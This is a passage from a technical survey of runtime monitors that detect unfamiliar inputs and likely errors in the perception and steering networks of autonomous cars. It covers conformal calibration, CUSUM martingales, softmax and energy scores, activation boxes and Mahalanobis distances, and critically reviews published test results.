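A rebuilding error of 0.09 means little on its own. Inductive conformal anomaly detection, a method by Laxhammar and Falkman, converts any anomaly score into a probability-like number by comparing it with scores of normal data. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, adapted it to camera images. It works as follows:

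1. Engineers split the normal data into a proper training set and a calibration set of *n* examples.
2. They train the scoring model, such as an autoencoder, on the proper training set only.
3. They compute the anomaly score of each calibration example and store the *n* scores.
4. On the road, the monitor scores the new input and counts how many calibration scores are at least as high.
5. It calculates the p-value, p = (count + 1) / (n + 1).
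6. It raises an alarm if p is no larger than ε, the false-alarm rate that the engineers are willing to accept.

If four of 999 calibration scores are higher than the new input's score, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.005. The monitor raises an alarm if ε is 0.01 but accepts the input if ε is 0.001.

The new score is the fifth highest of 1,000. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so its chance of ranking in the top five is 5 in 1,000, which is the value the formula gives.

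The "+ 1" counts the new input itself. Cai and Koutsoukos leave it out, which makes little difference in this example (4/999 instead of 5/1,000). But when every calibration score is lower than the new one, their p-value is exactly zero, which no finite set of examples can justify. With the "+ 1", the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a monitor with ε = 0.0001 needs at least 9,999 calibration examples.

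### What the calibration guarantees

The probability that the monitor raises an alarm on a normal input is guaranteed to be at most ε. This holds for any scoring model, even a poor one, provided that the new input and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable.

Video does not meet this condition. Successive frames show almost the same scene, so if one frame scores in the top 1%, the next probably will too. False alarms therefore come in bursts, and one odd road sign may cause ten small p-values in a row.

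In *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, a later version of their work, Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) shuffle the recorded frames before dividing them into training and calibration sets. This makes the two sets alike. But when both come from the same drive, many calibration frames are near-copies of training frames, so their scores may be unusually low. Frames from a new drive would then look stranger than they are, and the false-alarm rate could exceed ε.

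Changing weather causes a similar problem. Suppose engineers calibrate a monitor in dry weather with ε = 0.01, and drizzle raises the scores so that 10% of frames exceed the limit. The monitor will raise an alarm on all of those frames, even if the monitored network works perfectly well in drizzle.

The guarantee also does not limit how many faults the monitor misses, because the calibration uses only normal data. A monitor that gave each image a random score would also satisfy it. With ε = 0.01, such a monitor would raise an alarm on 1% of familiar images and miss 99% of wrong outputs.

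Bounding missed objects requires a different calibration. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets a detector's confidence threshold separately for fog, rain, snow and sand, and aims to bound the expected share of objects the detector misses. This requires labelled images from each kind of weather, because counting missed objects requires knowing where the objects are. The bound concerns the detector's own threshold, so it doesn't limit how many wrong outputs a separate anomaly monitor accepts.

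### Combining evidence over successive frames

Judging every frame separately produces too many alarms. At 20 frames per second, a 1% false-alarm rate means 720 false alarms per hour. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore combine many p-values into one number, called a martingale, which grows only if many of them are small.

It works like the capital of a gambler who bets on small p-values. Each p-value multiplies the capital by a·p^(a−1), where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how aggressive the bet is. With a = 0.5, a p-value of 0.005 multiplies the capital by about 7, and a p-value of 0.5 reduces it to 71%. Ten p-values of 0.005 turn a capital of 1 into more than 300 million, and ten of 0.5 reduce it to 1/32. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, as they should be for normal inputs, the capital stays the same on average. To avoid having to choose *a*, the method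 averages over all its values:

M = ∫₀¹ (a·p₁^(a−1)) · (a·p₂^(a−1)) · … · (a·p_N^(a−1)) da

The researchers built two monitors on this principle. One uses a variational autoencoder to produce *N* slightly different rebuilt versions of each frame, which yield *N* p-values and one martingale value M. A running sum then collects evidence from frame to frame. This is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure, a standard way to detect a change in a stream of data:

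S(now) = max(0, S(previous) + log M − δ)

The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. In one version, N was 10, δ was 6 and τ was 156. If log M jumps to 30 and stays there, S grows by 24 per frame and passes the threshold on the seventh frame. If log M jumps to 30 for only one frame, S rises to 24 and soon falls back to zero.

The other monitor uses deep support vector data description (SVDD), a network trained to map all normal images close to one central point. An image's anomaly score is its squared distance from that point after mapping. The monitor computes one p-value per frame, combines those from the last *N* frames into a value *M*, and raises an alarm when log *M* is too high.

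In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos wrote that the p-values in the autoencoder version were independent and evenly spread for normal inputs. Their 2022 article corrects this. All the rebuilt versions come from the same frame, so their p-values are not independent. The formal guarantee therefore doesn't extend to the combined alarm, and the false-alarm rate has to be measured.

### Tests on braking, steering and recorded drives

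The main test, from 2020, took place in the driving simulator CARLA. A car approached a stationary car from about 100 m away at 90 to 100 km/h. One network estimated the distance from the camera image, and another used the estimate to brake. The researchers trained the distance network on 8,160 images with rain set between 0 and 20 out of 100, and its average error on test images was 0.56 m. They trained both monitors on the same 8,160 images and calibrated them on 2,040 more.

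They then ran 200 simulated approaches. In 108 of them, the rain stayed within the training range. In the other 92, it grew heavier during the approach and exceeded 20. The rain changed only the image, not the grip of the tyres, but it could still cause a crash. In one run, the error in the estimated distance grew to almost 11 m and the car hit the obstacle.

| Monitor | False alarms in 108 normal runs | Missed among 92 rainy runs | Average delay |
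|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with CUSUM | 0 to 2 | 0 | 18 to 20 frames |
| SVDD with sliding window | 0 to 2 | 0 | 12 to 21 frames |

The ranges cover six settings of each monitor. At 20 frames per second, the delays are 0.6 to 1.0 seconds, during which a car at 95 km/h travels 16 to 28 m. However, the count starts when the rain setting passes 20, and the distance error is still small at that point.

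The low number of false alarms is limited evidence that the monitor would rarely raise them in longer use. A run lasts about seven seconds, so the 108 normal runs add up to roughly 13 minutes of driving. Even a setting with no false alarms in that time could produce several per hour. The researchers also chose δ and τ by searching for values that gave short delays, and they describe no separate set of runs for the final test.

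Some versions were too slow to process each frame before the next arrived 50 ms later. The autoencoder took about 75 ms to produce 20 rebuilt images. It took 37 ms to produce ten, and SVDD took about 2 ms per frame.

A second simulation tested an end-to-end driving network against attacks that used black lines painted on the road. The monitors detected all 105 attacks, but only 69 made the car crash. In the other 36 runs, the monitors correctly flagged an unusual input, although the attack failed. The researchers trained and calibrated the monitors on just 633 images, and they report no false-alarm rate for this test.

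The 2022 article adds recorded drives from a public Ford dataset. The training images came from one drive under cloudy skies on freeways and bridges, and the unfamiliar ones from a sunny drive through residential streets. The monitors raised no false alarms in 50 familiar sequences of 20 seconds and missed at most one of 50 unfamiliar ones. Detection took 10 to 16 frames, or about 1.4 to 2.3 seconds at the camera's seven frames per second. This was a fairly easy test because both the weather and the type of road had changed.

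In one simulation in normal weather, an autoencoder's anomaly score rose as the car passed a speed-limit sign, even though the sign was irrelevant to the distance estimate. The score rose because the autoencoder couldn't rebuild the sign accurately. In 2022, Cai and Koutsoukos tried weighting each pixel's error by how much the pixel contributes to the monitored network's output. This reduced the sign's effect, but the autoencoder monitor took about four frames longer to detect rain.

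### Features from a vision foundation model

More recent input monitors rely on vision foundation models, large networks that other developers have trained on huge, varied image collections. Such a model condenses an image into several hundred numbers, called features, which reflect its content better than raw pixels do. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four of these models: CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO.

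The monitor first computes the features of all the images used to train the monitored network. It then fits a density model, which estimates how common any combination of features is in that data. A new image whose features have a low density counts as unfamiliar. The team compared five ways of scoring the features, of which two generally worked best:

- A Gaussian mixture describes the features as a set of overlapping clouds. Each cloud has a centre, a spread and a weight, and the density at a point is the weighted sum over all clouds.
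- A normalising flow is a network that learns a reversible transformation *g*, which stretches and bends the features until they form a single standard bell-shaped cloud. The density of a feature vector *f* is the density of the bell-shaped cloud at g(f), multiplied by the factor by which *g* stretches or compresses the space around *f*.

The familiar images came from Cityscapes, the collection of street scenes mentioned earlier. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor wrongly accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The results in both columns were obtained with a normalising flow.

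| Unfamiliar images | Grounding DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 16% | 37% |
| Artificial objects inserted into street scenes | 2% | 43% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 67% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% | 21% |
| Artificial raindrops on the lens | 0% | 4% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% |
| Real night | 2% | 23% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% |

These are strong results for monitors trained without unfamiliar images. A network with the same design as the Grounding DINO version, but trained only on the general picture collection ImageNet, accepted 44% of the images with real obstacles and 53% of those with artificial objects. The choice of density model also mattered. When the team replaced the normalising flow with a simple measure of similarity to the average training image, Grounding DINO accepted 82% of the artificial objects instead of 2%.

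Real rain and light fog remained difficult to detect. DINOv2 accepted more than half of even the dense fog images, possibly because its features change little with the weather, which helps it recognise objects but makes fog harder to detect.

The test figures look better than they would be on the road, for two reasons. Keser and colleagues report the two best versions of each model, but a carmaker would have to choose one version before knowing which unfamiliar inputs will turn up. The threshold also rejects 5% of familiar images, or one false alarm per second at 20 frames per second. A stricter limit on false alarms would let more unfamiliar images through.

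The team also tested whether the monitor can pick out images on which another network does badly. They trained segmentation networks, which assign a class such as road or car to every pixel, on Cityscapes and tested them on street scenes from India. They measured accuracy by mean intersection over union, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over all classes. One network scored 43.6% on all the Indian images and 49.4% on the quarter that the monitor rated most familiar.

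So the score carries some information about errors, but discarding three quarters of the images gave an improvement of only six percentage points. An ordinary threshold would have been useless here. In a longer version of the study, the same monitor, set to accept 95% of familiar images, accepted almost none of the Indian ones, so it would have raised an alarm almost continuously.

### Which kind of score works best?

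Researchers often group input monitors by how they calculate their scores. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) distinguishes groups including reconstruction-based methods such as autoencoders, density-based methods such as Gaussian mixtures, and distance-based methods, which measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training data.

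A benchmark presented at a software-testing conference in April 2026 compared nine widely used detectors on simulated and real driving images. The detectors came from these three families and a fourth based on generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images by training two networks against each other. The benchmark used unfamiliar images created with three weather effects and four kinds of deliberate attack. The tests measured how well each detector separated these from normal images, how it performed at five thresholds, and how long it took.

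Distance-based detectors performed best overall and most consistently, with density-based ones close behind. Autoencoders and adversarial networks performed less consistently across tests and were less reliable under attacks and complex disturbances. This fits the weakness that Bouman and Heskes describe. Henriksson's group had also moved from its 2019 autoencoder to a distance-based method in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024).

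The benchmark simulated weather by adding effects to existing images, so its ranking may not carry over to real weather. In the tests by Keser and colleagues, the monitor that rejected every image with artificial raindrops accepted about a third of the images taken in real rain.

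## What do the network's activations and confidence reveal?

An input monitor gives an image the same anomaly score whether the monitored network handles it well or badly. A monitor can reflect the network's behaviour more closely by using values that the network already computes, namely the scores behind its final output and the activations of its hidden layers, which lie between input and output.

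Most research on such monitors concerns classifiers, networks that assign one class to a whole image. The usual test datasets are MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny images of animals, vehicles and other things), ImageNet (larger photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). Only GTSRB was collected on roads, and each of its images shows a single sign.

### Confidence

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, f₂, … into positive numbers that add up to 1. For class k it gives

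pₖ = e^(fₖ) / Σ e^(fᵢ)

where the sum runs over all classes. The class with the highest value becomes the output, and that value, the maximum softmax probability, is the network's confidence. The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the confidence is below a threshold such as 0.9.

Suppose a network classifies images as cars, trucks or buses, and outputs the logits 10, 4 and 3 for one image. Its confidence in "car" is e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + e⁴ + e³) ≈ 0.997.

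Softmax divides a total of 1 among the known classes and leaves no share for anything else, so a score of 0.997 for "car" doesn't mean there is a 99.7% probability that the image shows a car. A horse-drawn carriage that produces the same logits gets the same score. Ordinary training doesn't correct this, because it includes no unfamiliar images to teach the network to be less confident. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) trained a network on three classes of clothing and then gave it a fourth. The network tended to put nearly all the probability on one or two of the three known classes, just as it did for familiar clothes.

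Confidence can even rise as an input moves away from the training data, because it depends on the differences between logits, which have no upper limit. Logits of 2 and 1 give a confidence of 0.73, and logits five times as large, 10 and 5, give 0.993.

Confidence also doesn't help with a steering network, which outputs a single number without a softmax, or with a missed object that left no candidate box.

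### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a different score from the same logits:

E = −log Σ e^(fᵢ)

A high energy indicates an unfamiliar input. Training raises the logit of the correct class, which lowers the energy of the training images.

Softmax ignores the overall level of the logits, and the energy score doesn't. If the car produces 10, 4 and 3 and the carriage produces 7, 1 and 0, both get a confidence of 0.997, but their energies are −10.003 and −7.003. The two scores are related by

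log(confidence) = E + largest logit

Adding the energy and the largest logit gives −10.003 + 10 for the car and −7.003 + 7 for the carriage, so both come to −0.003. Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher largest logit, so adding the two cancels out much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 picture and an unfamiliar picture of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

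The confidence and energy scores were compared on a CIFAR-10 network and six collections of unfamiliar pictures. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the confidence monitor wrongly accepted 51% of the unfamiliar ones on average, and the energy monitor still accepted 33%. The average AUROC was only slightly higher for energy (0.919) than for confidence (0.909), and it was lower on two of the six collections. The energy score takes no extra computation, so it's a reasonable replacement for confidence.

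Like confidence, the energy score makes an unfamiliar input look very familiar if its logits are large. When the logits grow from 2 and 1 to 10 and 5, for example, the energy falls from −2.3 to −10.0, and lower energy indicates a more familiar input.

Liu and colleagues then retrained the network with extra unlabelled pictures to raise the energy on these and lower it on familiar ones. The share of wrongly accepted pictures dropped to 3%. However, retraining changes the monitored network itself and requires extra pictures similar enough to whatever turns up later.

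### Which neurons are on

The common activation rule described earlier sets negative sums to zero, so each neuron is either off (zero) or on (positive). *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) uses these on/off patterns to record how a network processes each class. For example, five neurons with activations 0.7, 0, 1.2, 0.1 and 0 have the pattern 10110.

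After training, engineers run the training images through the network again. For each class, they store the patterns that one of the last layers produces for correctly classified images. On the road, the monitor compares each new image's pattern with those stored for the predicted class. It measures the Hamming distance between two patterns, which is the number of positions in which they differ. For example, 10110 and 10010 have a distance of 1. If no stored pattern is within an allowed distance, the monitor raises an alarm.

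The allowed distance acts as the threshold. The table shows its effect on an MNIST network that misclassified 1.19% of the test digits. The last two columns are calculated from that error rate and the other figures.

| Allowed distance | Digits flagged | Share of flagged digits misread | Monitor recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% | 1.6% |
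| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% | 0.4% |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise that at a distance of 2 the monitor raises no alarm 99.4% of the time and that nearly a third of its alarms are justified. But at that setting it misses five out of six errors.

In a second test, on stop signs, the monitor tracked only 21 of a layer's 84 neurons, chosen because they influenced the output most. It flagged 33% of the images when it allowed no differences and 4.6% when it allowed three. With three allowed, the network had misclassified just over half of the flagged images.

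The method guarantees that every alarm marks a new pattern, meaning that no correctly classified training image produced a pattern within the allowed distance. Cheng and colleagues argue that this makes the monitor easier to certify than a statistical one. The guarantee does not cover whether the output is wrong, and most of the new patterns in the table came with correct outputs.

An earlier version of the monitor stored the on/off patterns in binary decision diagrams, which represent large sets of patterns compactly but limit the monitor to about 200 neurons in practice. According to the overview by Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, later versions compare the patterns directly, position by position, without the diagrams.

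### Boxes around activation values

An on/off pattern doesn't record how strongly a neuron responds, so activations of 0.1 and 50 both count as on. Henzinger and colleagues therefore store the range of each neuron's values. The ranges of two neurons form a rectangle, and those of more neurons form a box with more dimensions.

Suppose a class has three correctly classified training images, whose activations in two neurons are (0.2, 0.9), (0.4, 1.1) and (0.3, 1.0). The first neuron's activations range from 0.2 to 0.4 and the second's from 0.9 to 1.1. A new image with activations (0.35, 1.6) raises an alarm because 1.6 is above 1.1. The on/off monitor would accept this image because both neurons are on, as they were in all three training images.

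If the network gives a wrong prediction with activations (0.25, 1.05), the monitor accepts it. The image may show a truck that the network has mistaken for a car, but the activations of these two neurons are typical of a car. Any threshold on this box that rejects the error would also reject correct predictions with similar activations.

Suppose the training set also contains an image of this class that the network misclassified, with activations (0.9, 1.0). If the engineers include it, the first range grows to 0.2–0.9 and the area of the box increases from 0.04 to 0.14.

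| New image | Box from correct cases only | Box including (0.9, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.35, 1.6) | alarm | alarm |
| Wrong prediction at (0.25, 1.05) | accepted | accepted |
| Wrong prediction at (0.7, 1.0) | alarm | accepted |

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues measured this effect in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022). One of their networks misclassified only 127 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but in a two-dimensional map of the activations these images were often outliers that made the boxes much larger. They built one box per class, with and without the misclassified images, and compared the two versions in 54 test settings. Leaving out the misclassified images raised mean recall from 0.75 to 0.77, while mean precision stayed at 0.68.

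The gain is small but consistent across the settings, and it requires only filtering the training data. Cheng's and Henzinger's groups had already left out misclassified images. The filter doesn't help with errors inside the smaller box, which presumably make up much of the quarter that the monitor still missed.

### Several boxes and a graded score

A single box can also include a large gap between groups of activations, for example if cars seen from the front and cars seen from the side produce very different activations. Henzinger and colleagues instead sort each class's activations into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. At runtime, the monitor accepts an image if its activations lie in any box of the predicted class.

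Engineers can adjust the sensitivity by enlarging all boxes. In one MNIST test with five known and five unknown digits, making the boxes 9% larger removed every false alarm. More training data has a similar effect because it can only widen the ranges, which makes false alarms rarer and missed faults more common.

The original monitor only accepts or rejects, so it treats a value just outside a box the same as one far away. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) turns the box test into a graded anomaly score. One version counts how many neurons are out of range, and another adds up how far out they are. In the two-neuron example, (0.35, 1.6) and (0.41, 1.0) each have one neuron out of range, the first by 0.5 and the second by 0.01.

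When the network's confidence is low, the class it predicts may be the wrong one to check. The monitor can therefore compute a score for each class and average the scores, weighted by the softmax probabilities.

### Gaussian models and the Mahalanobis distance

A box depends only on the most extreme training cases. In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2021) instead describe each neuron's values with a bell curve, which depends on all cases. For each class, they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each neuron's values, and treat values between μ − 2σ and μ + 2σ as normal. If the values follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie in this interval.

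A single outlier then has little effect on the upper limit. If 999 correct cases have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, adding one misclassified case at 0.9 moves the limit from 0.5 to about 0.504, whereas a box would stretch to 0.9.

The monitor counts the neurons that are within their intervals and raises an alarm if there are too few. It can't require every neuron to be within its interval, because in a layer of 84 independent neurons, each with a 95% chance of being within its interval, only about 1% of normal images would pass.

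In tests by Hashemi and colleagues, this monitor mostly performed as well as the box monitor or better. But both methods sometimes had low detection rates and high false-alarm rates, which the researchers describe as problematic for industrial use.

Treating each neuron separately misses unusual combinations, as the intervals for image statistics did. The Mahalanobis distance takes combinations into account:

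M(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ · S⁻¹ · (x − μ))

Here *x* is the list of activations, *μ* the list of their means, and *S* the covariance matrix, which describes how much each neuron varies and how each pair of neurons varies together. Suppose two neurons have means of 0.3 and 1.0, standard deviations of 0.1, and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The point (0.4, 1.1), where both are high, has a distance of 1.0, while the point (0.4, 0.9), where one is high and the other low, has a distance of 4.5. Both points are corners of the box in the earlier example and lie within the single-neuron intervals, so only the Mahalanobis distance shows that the second is unusual.

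In the usual version, each class has its own mean but all classes share one covariance matrix, and the anomaly score is the distance to the nearest class mean. Yahiaoui and colleagues point out that real activations may not fit this assumption.

### What combining Gaussians and boxes achieved

*Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský et al., 2024), by a team from Audi and universities in Munich, Brno and Ingolstadt, combines the two approaches. The combined monitor sorts the activations of each class into clusters, as the box monitor does, then computes the μ ± 2σ intervals separately for each cluster. The clusters capture some of the relationships between neurons, and the bell curves limit the influence of outliers.

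Each monitor's threshold was set to accept 90% of the correctly classified images. The table shows what share of the errors on familiar images each monitor caught.

| Monitor | CIFAR-10 errors caught | GTSRB errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Gaussian monitor | 10.8% | 41.1% |
| Gaussian monitor with three clusters | 21.7% | 49.9% |

The combined monitor caught twice as many errors as the earlier one on CIFAR-10 and about a fifth more on GTSRB. But the earlier monitor's 10.8% on CIFAR-10 is hardly better than chance, since a monitor that raised alarms at random on 10% of images would catch 10% of the errors. Even the combined monitor missed more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10 errors and half of the GTSRB errors.

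The monitor based on the Mahalanobis distance caught 24.2% of the CIFAR-10 errors without clustering, slightly more than the combined monitor. Its detection rate fell to 20.1% with two clusters and 16.2% with three. Hashemi and colleagues don't explain the drop. It may occur because the covariance matrix already captures relationships between neurons, and splitting the data leaves fewer examples for estimating that matrix.

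Monitoring fewer neurons reduced error detection only slightly. The combined monitor still caught 19.6% of the CIFAR-10 errors when it used only the most influential quarter of the neurons.

### Results depend on the network and the layer

Yahiaoui and colleagues compared many scores on the same ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the AUROC for telling familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones with two common network designs. "Different" pictures come from collections of textures, plants, animals and other subjects, while "similar" ones are closer to the known classes and harder to recognise as new.

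| Anomaly score | ResNet-50, different | ResNet-50, similar | ViT-B/16, different | ViT-B/16, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Graded boxes | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance for similar pictures on one network and beat confidence on the other. A carmaker therefore can't assume that the best monitor for a published network will also be the best for its own. The graded boxes did well on both designs, but SCALE, a method that rescales activations while the network runs, did better still on ResNet-50, with 0.97 and 0.81. All these figures are for recognising unfamiliar pictures, not wrong outputs.

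The choice of layer also affects detection. In an MNIST test by Hashemi and colleagues, monitoring the fifth of eight layers caught 45% of the unfamiliar digits, while monitoring the last caught 74%. Later layers combine simple features such as edges into more meaningful ones, which are usually more useful for classifiers.

Adding earlier layers can still help with some inputs. On CIFAR-100, extending the graded boxes from the second-to-last layer to four earlier ones raised the AUROC for very different pictures from 0.83 to 0.90, but lowered it for similar pictures from 0.80 to 0.76. For lidar detectors, Yatbaz and colleagues report that early layers are more informative than later ones because their finer spatial resolution suits sparse point clouds.

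### From one label to many objects

The monitors above compare the network's activations with those typical of the predicted class. A street scene may contain a dozen cars and three pedestrians, so an object detector has no single predicted class. *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2022) adapts the Gaussian monitor to PolyYOLO, a network that detects objects in camera images.

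They first considered keeping one set of intervals per class. An image with a car and a pedestrian would then contribute to both sets. But the pedestrian may affect only a small fraction of the neurons, and a different fraction depending on where she stands, so the "pedestrian" intervals would mostly describe roads, buildings and sky. The monitor would also have to repeat almost the same check for every class in the image.

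The team therefore dropped the classes and computed one interval per neuron from all training images. The anomaly score is the share of neurons outside their intervals. They set the threshold with the conformal method described earlier. They computed the intervals from 500 Cityscapes images, calibrated the monitor on 100 more, and set the accepted false-alarm rate at 5%.

They tested two versions, which monitored different late layers, on 100 images of each kind. The attack in the table changes each pixel slightly in the direction that most disturbs the network's output.

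| Images | Alarms, last hidden layer | Alarms, layer before it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered Cityscapes | 3 | 6 |
| Faint noise | 7 | 9 |
| Moderate noise | 91 | 92 |
| Strong noise | 100 | 100 |
| Weak attack | 65 | 61 |
| Moderate attack | 92 | 89 |
| Strong attack | 100 | 100 |
| KITTI | 100 | 100 |
| A2D2 (Audi's own recordings) | 100 | 100 |

The monitor clearly detects strong disturbances. With faint noise, it flagged 7 to 9 images, hardly more than the 3 to 6 unaltered images it flagged by mistake. This is worrying because PolyYOLO already missed many objects under faint noise, although it still found large ones.

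The perfect results on KITTI and A2D2 are ambiguous. Both collections show ordinary driving, and KITTI was recorded in a German city, like much of Cityscapes. Hashemi and colleagues count every alarm on these images as correct because the images come from another source. They don't report how often PolyYOLO's detections were wrong, so many of these alarms may have been raised on images where its detections were correct.

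Because the monitor gives each image only one score, it can't show which detection is doubtful. If a pedestrian affects only a few neurons, the score may barely change when the network misses her.

### Steering and a built-in rejection class

A steering network outputs a quantity instead of a class. For such networks, Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest using one set of boxes for all the training data, but they haven't tested this.

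Burruss, Ramakrishna and Dubey (2021), in *Deep-RBF Networks for Anomaly Detection in Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems*, took the opposite route and turned steering into classification. They divided the range from 30° left to 30° right into ten classes of 6° each. They then replaced the network's last layers with a radial basis function (RBF) layer, which stores one typical set of features, a prototype, for each class. The squared distance between an image's features f(x) and the prototype Wₖ of class k is

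φₖ = ‖f(x) − Wₖ‖²

The class with the nearest prototype becomes the steering command. Unlike softmax, this layer leaves room for "none of these". The probability of rejecting the image is

P(reject) = 1 / [(1 + e^(λ−φ₁)) · (1 + e^(λ−φ₂)) · … · (1 + e^(λ−φ₁₀))]

where λ is a positive number chosen before training. With λ = 5, an image that matches one prototype exactly makes one factor about 149, so the probability of rejection is below 1%. If all ten distances are 20, every factor is almost exactly 1 and the probability is close to 100%.

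The team tested the network on a model car at one-tenth scale, using black lines across the track as an attack. The test set had 908 normal images and 120 with a line. The network detected 91% of the attacked images with 96% precision, or about four false alarms. These figures are biased upward, because the team chose the rejection threshold of 0.6 after looking at the scores of the same images. Without that threshold, the network rejected a quarter of the normal images.

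In 12 trial runs past the lines, a version of the network without the RBF layer left the track eight times. The RBF version left it twice, stopped safely seven times and drove on successfully three times.

The RBF network is also fast because one network both steers and monitors. It took 44 ms per image on a desktop computer, compared with 65 ms for an ordinary steering network plus 53 ms for a separate autoencoder. But the car can steer only in steps of 6°, and engineers have to redesign and retrain the monitored network. Finer steps would improve the steering, but according to Burruss and colleagues they would also make the detection more sensitive.

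### Computing cost, access and updates

Most of these monitors add little computation because they use logits and activations that the monitored network already computes. They differ more in what they store and what access to the network they need.

| Monitor | Access needed | What it stores | After a network update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence or energy | Class scores or logits | A threshold | Recalibrate the threshold |
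| On/off patterns | Hidden activations | Patterns for each class | Rebuild |
| Boxes | Hidden activations | Two limits per neuron and box | Rebuild |
| Single-neuron Gaussians | Hidden activations | Mean and standard deviation per neuron and class | Rebuild |
| Mahalanobis distance | Hidden activations | Class means and a covariance matrix | Rebuild |
| RBF rejection class | Design and training of the network | Prototypes inside the network | Retrain with the network |

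For a layer of 2,048 neurons, a box has 4,096 limits, while a covariance matrix has about 4.2 million entries. Checking a box takes one comparison per limit. On a laptop, the monitor by Henzinger and colleagues took about 2 seconds to check 10,000 MNIST digits using four layers. The on/off monitor with decision diagrams took 17 seconds using a single layer and ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons.

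Access to the network's internals can be a bigger obstacle than computing time. If a supplier delivers a detector as a sealed component that outputs only boxes, labels and confidences, the carmaker can't read its activations and may not get the logits needed for the energy score.

Retraining changes what each neuron responds to. A neuron that responded to wheels may respond to shadows after an update, so the monitor can no longer use its old range. Rebuilding the monitor is quick and automatic. Yahiaoui and colleagues needed about 60 seconds for CIFAR-100, most of it spent running the training images through the network. Engineers then have to set a new threshold and measure the recall and false-alarm rate again on labelled data, which takes longer and is necessary even if the monitor's code hasn't changed.

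## Does an unfamiliar input mean a wrong output?

Most of the monitors described so far measure how unfamiliar an input or its activations are. Researchers usually test them by mixing ordinary images with images from another source and counting how many of the latter the monitor flags. But a monitor in a car needs to detect when the network's output is wrong, and a network can handle an unfamiliar image well or fail on an ordinary one.

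### Model scope and familiar inputs

Guérin and colleagues express the difference in symbols. Let *f* be the monitored network and Ω an oracle, an imaginary function that returns the right answer for every input *x*. The model scope of *f* is then

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect monitor accepts every input in D_f and raises an alarm on all others. Guérin and colleagues call this task out-of-model-scope detection. Outputs such as steering commands are never exactly right, so Dario and colleagues include in D_f every input on which the network is acceptably accurate.

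OOD detection relies on another set, D_ID, which contains all inputs from the same source as the training data. A perfect OOD detector accepts every input in D_ID and flags the rest. This definition doesn't depend on the network *f*, so if engineers replace *f* with a better network trained on the same data, the perfect OOD detector raises the same alarms, even though the model scope and the perfect monitor change.

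Comparing the two sets gives four cases:

| | Output right (inside the model scope) | Output wrong (outside the model scope) |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input: OOD detector accepts** | correct output in use | missed fault |
| **Unfamiliar input: OOD detector raises an alarm** | false alarm | caught fault |

The false alarms occur when the network generalises, meaning that it correctly handles inputs unlike those it learned from. As generalisation improves, a perfect OOD detector raises more false alarms. The missed faults are errors on familiar inputs, such as the large sideslip errors on the training track.

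A classifier can't be right about a new class, because the correct label isn't among its outputs. Tests with new classes therefore contain no false alarms in which the input is unfamiliar but the output is correct. An object detector can produce such cases. For example, a sofa beside the road makes the image unfamiliar, but the detector can still draw correct boxes around the two pedestrians behind it.

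Both terms describe what a monitor should achieve, and the same anomaly score can serve either goal, but the goal determines how a test is scored. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) describes a monitor that flags a familiar image the network has misclassified. An OOD test counts this as a false alarm, even though the alarm stopped a wrong output. Later work such as *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) instead judges monitors by whether they detect the network's errors.

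### A perfect OOD detector still misses errors

Guérin and colleagues measured how many of a network's errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They knew which set each test image came from, so they could simulate the detector with a program that flags every image from the unfamiliar set.

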